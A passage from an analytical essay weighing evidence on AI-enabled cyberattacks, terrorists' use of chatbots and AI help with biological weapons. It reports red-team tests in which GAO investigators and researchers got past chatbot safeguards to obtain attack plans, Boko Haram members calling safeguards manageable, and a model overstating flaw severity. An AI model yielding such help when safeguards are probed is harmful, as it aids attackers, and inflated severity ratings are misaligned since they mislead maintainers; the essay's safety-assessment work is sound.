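| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
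| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms reviewed a sixth of the candidates and confirmed 94.2 percent of those, which largely answers Khlaaf's and Schneier's question about false alarms, but only for that sixth. The rate is also generous because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review.

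VulnCheck drew a much harsher conclusion in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It used Anthropic's ledger, a list of 7,349 findings that the company had reported or planned to report. The ledger listed 217 as fixed, 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, 1,654 as duplicates, 419 as withdrawn and 193 as not yet sent. VulnCheck compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates and called the result "a staggering failure".

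This comparison is unfair, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. Patrick Cornelißen, a German technology writer, also noticed that VulnCheck had used the lower of two figures for fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, while only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. As a share of reports sent, fixes come to about 12 percent by the dashboard's count and 4 percent by the ledger's.

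Whether progress appears to have stalled also depends on which figure is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and early November. But its researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) recorded 421 fixes on the dashboard in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and by that measure maintainers had since fixed 208 more. The dashboard count may contain mistakes, because Anthropic finds some of these fixes by having Claude search for them. The ledger's total of reported findings also more than doubled over the same period, and many maintainers had probably not yet had their 90 days.

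The news article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) introduced an error by describing the 4,866 reported flaws as almost 13 percent of the 5,276 that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. They are 92 percent of those 5,276 and 13 percent of all the candidates.

VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has an interest in being the authority on them, but some of its criticisms hold up well. Garrity compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings, so the model was overstating the threat. The original claim of "thousands" of serious flaws probably still holds. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 open-source flaws that Mythos rated as serious and agreed with about 62 percent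 of those ratings. If the rest were similar, nearly 3,900 of the flaws would be serious.

Volunteers also had to sort real flaws from false alarms. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos. Only one was a security flaw, and its severity was low. In November, he had gone through 34 of 45 new reports. He had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and not yet decided on nine. Most software would probably yield more serious flaws, since curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world. But Stenberg's experience shows that the 94.2 percent figure is a poor guide to reports that skip the outside review.

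Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it did not have enough people to check its findings. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of them on to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, and the rest were real flaws that the people who could fix them did not know about.

### Whether other models could do the same

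The evidence that Mythos was uniquely powerful is much weaker, especially for finding flaws. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combined about fifteen tests, which mostly measured the ability to write exploits, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. These estimates are rough, with plausible ranges of 3 to 13 months for Mythos and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5.

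Some people thought GPT-5.5 and Mythos were equally capable. Epoch AI explains that they were often comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos, or relying on tests where both models scored close to the maximum. On AISI's company network test, GPT-5.5 and the early version of Mythos each finished 3 of 10 attempts, while the later version finished 6.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organizations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just given many organizations free credits to look for flaws. If a company spends ten times as much on a search, it will probably find more even with last year's model. Nobody seems to have published the comparison that would settle this, in which Mythos and an older model get the same budget and code.

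The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. This weakens the claim that only Mythos could have found them, but recognizing a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines. A model that flags all code as suspicious would also catch every real flaw. Schneier mentions research on similar models that caught nearly every real flaw but also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in patched code.

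The security company XBOW tested Mythos with ten experts and called it "a major advance". Mythos missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. It succeeded about 92 percent of the time, compared with about 88 percent for GPT-5.5, but the gap looks wider in a chart of successes per failure, where Mythos scored about 11 and GPT-5.5 about 7.5. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money, so Mythos was not always the best choice for an attacker who cares about cost.

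Mythos was therefore ahead of its rivals in the spring of 2026, clearly so at writing exploits, but only by months. Anthropic did not claim much more than that. It wrote in April that such abilities would soon spread, and in May Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

### What happened when similar models spread

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that spring, and Epoch AI noted in June that no catastrophe had followed. That same month, Anthropic publicly released a Mythos-class model with safeguards. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, took this as proof that the danger had been hype. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle" and compared the episode to GPT-2.

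The quiet months are some evidence against an immediate disaster, but only weak evidence about what Mythos would have done without safeguards. GPT-5.5 was weaker at writing exploits, and Anthropic's public model had safeguards meant to block the most dangerous requests, while Anthropic's warning was mainly about models similar to Mythos that lacked them. A closer test of that warning began in the autumn, when, according to Anthropic, a Chinese model came close to Mythos at exploiting flaws and the British authorities saw AI-assisted attacks rise.

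That rise fits Anthropic's prediction that attacks would become more frequent. But Mythos was notable for finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and the attackers in Britain mostly used known weaknesses and cheaper models. The severe damage to economies and public safety that Anthropic said was possible had not happened by early December.

By November 9, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 known flaws (CVEs) for 2026, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, so this increase does not mean that attacks doubled. But if that share stayed the same, attackers would still exploit more flaws. At 1 percent, for example, the number would rise from about 480 to about 930.

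Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck presented this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before anyone could use them, which was the purpose of the project.

### Whether Anthropic should have held it back

Anthropic had to decide in April, without knowing any of this, whether to release a model that could write working exploits for widely used software. It did not yet have safeguards it trusted. As with GPT-2, the company could release the model later but could not take it back once released, so a delay of about two months was reasonable even if the chance of serious harm was small.

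Anthropic also had a commercial motive, since it charged for restricted access, which OpenAI never did with GPT-2. But in June it released a version with safeguards to everyone, and it has since offered the less restricted versions to any security professional who qualifies. A company that mainly wanted to keep its product exclusive would have had little reason to do either.

Anthropic's handling of the delay deserves more criticism than the delay itself. It could have answered the most important objection six weeks earlier by publishing its false-positive rate in April, which would not have made anyone less safe. The head start also went mostly to companies that were already well equipped to use it. Palo Alto Networks put out more than five times as many fixes as usual in one release. By late May, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them,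 and some had asked it to slow down.

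## What is known of terrorists' use of chatbots

Claims about terrorists' use of chatbots are harder to check than claims that Mythos found a flaw in a program, which the program's maintainers can verify. Terrorists hide how they use chatbots, and AI companies can see some of the conversations but rarely publish them. For several years after ChatGPT came out, the public evidence was mainly propaganda that researchers found online, and many specialists concluded that terrorists were making little use of AI in attacks.

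### The skeptical case

Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined generative AI in a report published in July 2025. He expected terrorists to exploit it and considered seven possible kinds of harm, but according to Computer Weekly he regarded the risk as still theoretical. He worried that a chatbot might radicalize someone without a human recruiter. He described "a closed loop of terrorist radicalisation" between the chatbot and a lonely, unhappy person already looking for extreme answers. But he noted that the chatbot's responses would depend largely on what the person asked.

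A few cases resemble what Hall described. On Christmas Day 2021, police at Windsor Castle arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who had a crossbow. He had talked to a chatbot he thought of as his girlfriend about killing the Queen. The conversations do not show whether he would have given up the plan without the chatbot. In Ingram's *The Handler Was the App*, a former State Department counterterrorism official recounts a lawsuit over Google's Gemini. A Florida man's father alleges that the chatbot convinced his son that it was a conscious being in captivity, and sent him out armed in September 2025 to intercept a truck. No truck came, and the man killed himself days later. Google says that Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The allegations are unproven. The man had no political cause, so the case is only loosely connected to terrorism.

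David Wells, a former United Nations counterterrorism analyst, argued in September 2025 that terrorists were adopting AI slowly. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described terrorist groups' use of AI in Africa as "emerging, with little sophistication".

Skeptics also argued more generally that terrorists tend to prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and simple. Terrorists work in secret, often with little money or training, and a weapon that fails may kill its user or lead the police to the group. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA adopted for its bombs a Swiss timer made to remind drivers when their parking ran out. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological weapons but never showed that it could use them in a serious attack, while other terrorists were killing people with knives and trucks.

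On this view, terrorists quickly adopt new ways of communicating because they want an audience, but they are conservative about how they kill. They were early users of television and livestreaming. President Obama warned in 2009 that al-Qaeda wanted to launch cyberattacks, but by the spring of 2026 nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to any terrorist organization. Skeptics worried that speculation about AI could start an availability cascade and draw money away from countering more likely threats.

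This argument explains well why terrorists avoid exotic weapons, but it gives little reason to expect them to avoid chatbots. Broekaert and Clarke summarize a version by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, in which violent groups adopt technologies that are easy to get, fairly cheap, easy to hide, simple to use and on general sale. A chatbot has nearly all of these qualities. Its main weakness is reliability, since a wrong answer about explosives can kill the person who trusts it. Attackers can also use new technology to plan a killing by an old method. The man who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses.

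Most skeptics accepted that chatbots could make research and planning faster, but doubted that they would let terrorists do anything they could not do before. Subrahmanian (2026) similarly wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that AI would not transform terrorism overnight but would lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning. That article appeared on July 10, 2026, the same day as the study that most challenged the idea of slow adoption.

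### Interviews with former members of Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who had been researching Boko Haram for almost a decade, conducted the study. Boko Haram is a jihadist movement based in northeastern Nigeria, where the conflict has killed about 43,000 people. One of its two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), belongs to the Islamic State's network. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions. According to ADF Magazine, they were mid-level commanders and technical specialists who had last been involved in 2024.

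News accounts differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, and France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) dates the latest to mid-2025. Juelich (2026), the best authority, dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026 in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. The earlier dates are probably those of the events the interviewees described. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, distinguishes the interviews from the events, reporting interviews over the preceding year about the use of AI in 2024 and up to mid-2025.

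The interviewees were describing from memory chatbots that were much weaker than those on sale when the study came out. If all of them had left by the end of 2024, anything they said about 2025 was also second-hand.

Former members described chatbots as advisers that the group consulted about almost any practical problem. Members used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, improve bombs, plan attacks and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. One said that the group's bombs had become more powerful, and another said that it had learned to send smaller, better coordinated units into battle.

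Interviewees told Juelich that both factions also had specialist AI teams. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* gives the size of these teams as five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots and had to send questions through a commander or one of the teams. Islamic State operatives had trained ISWAP members since about 2023 and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The chatbots sometimes refused to help, but the safeguards failed often enough that former members called the restrictions manageable.

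The story that news outlets repeated most is about ISWAP fighters who kept dying in the trenches around army bases. A commander asked a chatbot how to jump the trenches on motorcycles, as he had seen in a film. Ingram writes that the fighters later took the base. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that 18 of them died in training and eight made the jump. Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but the motorcycle training still seems to have involved a lot of trial and error.

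Nobody has published evidence that would let outsiders confirm these accounts. As Ingram points out, the study has no server logs or forensic evidence to support it. Former fighters may misremember events from two years earlier or exaggerate how advanced their group was. They may also credit a chatbot with improvements that came from experience or from their foreign trainers. If several of them heard the same story in the same camp, their agreement would not independently confirm it.

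There are also good reasons to believe the main point. The men who admitted working on bombs were not obviously trying to make themselves look good. Members of two rival factions, trained through different contacts, gave similar accounts. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research. It is unlikely that all 27 people invented the laptops, the lessons and the teams, so the skeptics were almost certainly wrong about how quickly at least one large group had adopted AI.

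The study is much weaker evidence that chatbots made the group more dangerous. According to HSToday, it doesn't measure how much chatbots improved Boko Haram's abilities or claim that they enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. But according to a passage of the report quoted by ASIS International, several AI-assisted improvements together "enabled complex operations" that no single one would have allowed. The interviews can't support a claim that strong, because nobody knows what the factions would have done without chatbots.

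Attack figures do not show whether AI has made terrorist groups more effective. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that ISWAP's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025. AI could have caused such a rise by making the group better at fighting, but so could capturing more weapons or facing a weaker army. Most of the AI use that Juelich's interviewees described also dates from 2024, the year with fewer attacks.

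Some of the coverage went further than Juelich did. The Decoder's headline referred to "terrorist groups", although Juelich wrote about one movement. The OECD monitor's software called AI's role in deadly attacks "pivotal", which the interviews do not show.

Juelich also complained that public discussion concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. Some former members had been open to such weapons, but the uses they described were conventional. Breaking Defense (2026) published a similar argument that AI companies had hired specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but done much less about ordinary attacks. Terrorist bombings have often killed more people than the deadliest chemical terrorist attack.

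### Plots in Europe and North America

Evidence from Europe and North America comes mostly from police investigations of individuals and small groups. In October 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, published *"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, an analysis of twelve violent plots in which people used chatbots. It leaves out propaganda to focus on whether AI played a part in preparing attacks. It counts "at least eleven" plots since the start of 2025, so the twelfth may be older.

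Studying only plots that involved chatbots is a sensible way to learn what plotters ask them for. But it cannot show whether chatbots make plots more common or more likely to succeed, because that would require a comparison with plots that did not involve them. ICCT's examples also include suspected plots that did not lead to attacks. For instance, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning to attack a school. They allege that he used AI in "the potential planning" but have released few details.

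Even after an attack, it is hard to judge how much a chatbot contributed. On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him only information already public on the internet, along with warnings. As a Special Forces soldier, he presumably had other sources.

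In May a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to the FBI, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged an acquaintance with sending him large quantities of a chemical for the bomb. The acquaintance's alleged help is easy to identify, but to assess how much the chatbot helped, investigators would have to know what the bomber had already learned from the acquaintance or the internet.

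Research by Broekaert and Webber, cited in Small Wars Journal, found a significant increase in documented plots involving commercial AI tools during 2025. Some increase was likely even if the tools were useless to terrorists. Suppose police uncover 100 plots a year and plotters use chatbots about as often as everyone else. If the share of people who use chatbots rises from 10 to 40 percent, police will find them in 40 plots instead of 10, even though plots are no more common or dangerous than before.

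Counts of deaths have the same problem. Tech Against Terrorism, which works with governments and technology companies, lists more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism or mass violence. Ingram reports that the list connects those cases to more than 70 deaths. If an attacker asked a chatbot one useless question and then killed ten people, all ten deaths would presumably count toward such a total.

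*AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers two ways a chatbot could help plotters. It could improve their technical skill, and it could make them harder to detect, either by giving them good advice on avoiding the police or by removing their need to contact other people for help. The effect on detection could matter even if a chatbot provides only information available in a library, since a plotter who asks an accomplice for advice may be talking to an informant. But a chatbot can also make plotters easier to catch, because a company may notice the conversation or police may find it on a suspect's phone.

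When people run open models on their own computers, the company that made the model cannot monitor how they use it. War on the Rocks published a warning that such models would be "catnip for violent non-state actors" because they are free, effective and outside the big companies' control. The writer co-founded Cinder, which sells safety services to AI companies, and he disclosed this commercial interest. He is right about monitoring, but that does not show how many terrorists use open models. Juelich's interviewees mostly named commercial chatbots.

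### What tests of chatbots show

Researchers can also put terrorists' questions to chatbots and study the answers. These are easier to check than a former fighter's memory, but they show only what a chatbot will write. A terrorist still has to understand the answer, obtain what he needs and avoid mistakes. Ingram notes that amateurs regularly fail at violence for reasons a chatbot cannot fix, such as stress, lack of money and having nobody to trust.

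Tech Against Terrorism published the largest test of this kind on July 1, 2026. It sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models and found 32 percent of the answers "genuinely usable", according to DW. The models refused 57 percent of the requests outright. They refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but were much less strict about some simpler weapons. This fits the complaint that AI companies focus on the most spectacular dangers.

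Tech Against Terrorism designed the test and set its standard for a usable answer. It called such answers "usable uplift", which Ingram explains as help beyond what a search engine provides. That standard is important, but judging an answer to be better than a search engine's does not measure how much better anyone would do with it.

The test probably understates how often determined users can get an answer. It used single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of terrorist activity that Tech Against Terrorism had identified. The average also hides large differences between models. Claude and Falcon3 were the safest, two Mistral models were among the worst, and open models with their safety controls removed complied with almost everything. A terrorist can choose the most helpful model, so the worst result matters more than the average.

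Tech Against Terrorism itself paid for the test, and has offered its list of terrorist activities to AI developers for their own testing. Its director, Adam Hadley, is also the chief executive of an AI consultancy, according to CTC Sentinel (2025). These interests are a reason for another group to repeat the test, but they do not suggest that the answers were invented.

The result changed as others reported it. Tech Against Terrorism wrote that a third of the responses were usable, but ICCT's article reported this as a third of the models. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed. The share of usable responses does not determine the share of models that fail. If every model gave usable answers to 32 percent of requests, either all of the models or none of them would fail, depending on where the testers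 set the pass mark.

*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) covered both the test and a real attack, the deadly explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. Members of a group aligned with al-Qaeda had reportedly used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. This is evidence that terrorists consulted a chatbot before an attack. The test is evidence only of how chatbots answer researchers, though a reader of the headline could easily think it had found models assisting attacks.

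The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against harmful content online, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-olds in Ireland and the United States who were interested in school shootings, bombings or assassinations, and collected 720 responses. According to AI CERTs, eight of the ten chatbots gave "actionable instructions".

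The test is a good reason to worry about how chatbots treat children, because a responsible adult would not answer such questions from a 13-year-old even if the information were in a library. It is a much weaker reason to think the answers would make an attack more likely to succeed. "Actionable" can describe information that anyone could look up, and the count of eight chatbots does not show how often each one helped. The Center also had an interest in finding support for its campaign for stricter rules, though it worked with CNN.

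The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, did more to check the answers it got. *Artificial Intelligence*, which GAO released on November 18, 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok from that spring. Two of the platforms produced information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two produced information for an attack on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted in every case but did not stop GAO's investigators.

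GAO judged the plans viable after doing its own research and surveillance and interviewing experts, which makes its judgment more credible than a tester's impression of a chatbot's answer. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' opinion is the only evidence that they would have worked. The investigators may also have been better than most would-be attackers at asking questions and recognizing bad answers.

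According to GAO, the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Of the three tests, this one comes closest to a comparison with planning without AI. The time saved seems to be an estimate, since the summary mentions no second team that tried to produce the same plans without AI. If the estimate is right, the advantage was speed, which is roughly what the skeptics had conceded. Saving weeks could still matter a great deal, because the police would have less time to find a plotter.

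GAO's summary for general readers overstates the result in one place. It describes "verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm", while the detailed findings describe "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor". Juelich later wrote that the chatbots had helped "would-be terrorists", but they had helped only government investigators.

The GAO test weakens one reply to Juelich's study. AI companies told *The New York Times* in July that their safeguards had improved significantly since 2024, the period that most of her interviewees described. That may well be true, but GAO's investigators still got past the safeguards of all four platforms in spring 2026.

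### How far the evidence goes

The studies and cases support different conclusions, depending on which of the five grades of evidence they provide:

| Grade | Evidence on terrorism | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers a harmful request | Tests by Tech Against Terrorism, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and GAO | Chatbots often answer, and safeguards can fail |
| The model completes a task in a test | GAO's plans | Chatbots can help assemble plans that experts consider feasible, but nobody has tested the plans in practice |
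| Someone uses it for harm | Juelich's interviews, ICCT's plots and the police cases | Members of an active terrorist group and several individual attackers have used chatbots |
| It helps them do better than they otherwise would | Former fighters' accounts of better bombs and tactics, and GAO's estimate of time saved | Some improvement is plausible, but nobody has measured it against a baseline |
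| Harm results | Las Vegas, Palm Springs and New Delhi | People who used chatbots have carried out attacks, but the chatbots' share in the harm is unknown |

So the skeptics' claim about adoption looks weak, while their claim about its effect has not been properly tested. Boko Haram is also unusual. It is a large movement with territory, experienced fighters and Islamic State support, and its specialists could combine a chatbot's advice with what they already knew, so its experience is a poor guide to what a lone teenager could do. A novice might gain more because he starts with less, or nothing because he cannot tell good advice from bad.

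Researchers could measure part of the difference without building anything dangerous. Volunteers could solve planning problems with either a chatbot or a search engine, and experts could grade the answers without knowing which tool each volunteer had used. Experiments on biological weapons have used similar comparisons. Such a trial would show little about whether people could carry out their plans under pressure, but it would let researchers measure the time saved rather than estimate it.

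AI companies hold much of the missing evidence about real groups. When asked about Juelich's study, OpenAI and Anthropic described their rules and safeguards in statements to the Washington Examiner for *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Neither company confirmed or disputed the former fighters' accounts in its statement. The companies may be unable to identify the users, or unwilling to reveal what they know about them.

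Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a center where company representatives and government officials with security clearances could compare conversations, intelligence and interviews. She told the newspaper that Juelich's evidence was "not perfect" by itself but could become very valuable when combined with these other sources. Some of the results could appear in the yearly assessment of terrorists' use of AI that the House voted to require.

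## What is known of AI and biological weapons

In July 2023, Dario Amodei warned a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps that kept most people from carrying out a large biological attack. The same fear was behind SB 1047 and is why the public versions of Claude now refuse many questions about biology. No such attack has happened in the more than three years since, but these attacks are so rare that this is weak evidence about whether the warning was right.

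*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin, a natural poison, since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the plotters generally made crude, impure material. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them. If a serious attack happened once every 50 years on average and AI tripled that rate, there would still be about a 74 percent chance of five years passing without an attack, compared with 90 percent if AI made no difference.

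Evidence that could settle the matter sooner is often secret, partly for good reason. A full account of what a chatbot explained to a tester might help an attacker, and nobody can patch a dangerous virus the way software companies fix a flaw before publishing it.

Safeguards also make independent testing harder. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully test Anthropic's public model because it refused some of their questions or passed them to a weaker model. Some testers held back their own questions because Anthropic keeps users' prompts for 30 days.

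### The first claims and the missing baseline

In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and outlined how people might obtain them. Critics objected that the exercise had no comparison group of students who spent the same hour with a search engine.

Two studies in January 2024 compared people with and without access to a chatbot. The research institute RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a chatbot as well. Experts who graded the plans found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students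 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Both studies are out of date because they tested chatbots from 2023, and chatbots have since become much better at biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with programming, leading models matched or beat experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet.

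None of this involved beginners handling living cells, which is where many biologists expected them to fail.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The chatbots' safety filters were off, so the trial tested what the models could do rather than how often they refused.

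Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

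The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: the cells, the DNA and the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the chatbot group's rate to the other group's is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

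"No significant difference" means that chance could easily have produced a gap like the one observed, not that the chatbots had no effect. With only nine successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if 12 people with chatbots had succeeded, and still only five without, the difference would have narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8 percent without chatbots and 40.4 percent with them. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

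Most of the secondary results favored the chatbots. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at keeping cells alive, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the others. That gap just missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. Chatbot users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, chatbot users had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that chatbots multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots most likely gave a modest benefit, but the pooled estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

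During the trial, participants who used chatbots came to think less of them, while those without chatbots grew more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, was one of the trial's funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. It is unclear whether the result served the industry, since it weakened claims about the models' power but helped companies that wanted to reassure regulators.

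Before seeing the results, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12 percent without chatbots and 27 percent with them, so they overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also expected danger to rise less than laboratory performance. They thought that even if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit, the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would only double.

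### Why the result has aged

The trial ended in August 2025, and companies have released several generations of models since then. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' notebooks and chatbot conversations, gives a reason for caution. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 chatbot users who requested materials for the DNA task had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that their lack of manual skill was the obstacle. The later study found that many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60, 27 used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method. Only the other 29 had any chance of success, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded.

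The chatbots had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes. Better advice would probably have helped more people succeed, but not necessarily at the same 41 percent rate, because those who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

Rodriguez's team came from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Nine days earlier, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) had argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that lack of laboratory experience is a poor defense against misuse, because the simplest path requires only basic skills. That article also came from SecureBio, and Mak worked on both. The trial partly supports its argument, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to keep cells alive. But only about one in 15 completed all the core tasks, and they had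 a fully equipped and stocked laboratory and didn't have to hide from the police.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either the company's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant. One person earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's combined score, so a single capable volunteer could have skewed the comparison. Comparing Beam with another chatbot was a sensible way to judge whether releasing Beam would add to the danger, but it can't show how much more either model helps than a search engine does. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

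No published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained scientists. They may matter more than beginners because they can recognize a wrong answer and already know how to handle equipment. In a planning exercise that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable.

### How companies decide that a model is too dangerous

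AI companies first define a threshold by naming a kind of user and what the model would have to help that user do. They then give the model biology questions, compare plans that people write with and without it, and ask experts to spend hours trying to get dangerous help from it. Finally, they judge whether the model is over the threshold based on all the results together rather than any single score.

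Of Anthropic's two main thresholds for biological weapons, the lower concerns serious help with known weapons for people with a basic technical education, and the upper concerns new weapons. In May 2025, after testing Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold, according to Anthropic's *System card* (2025). It released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent that July, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

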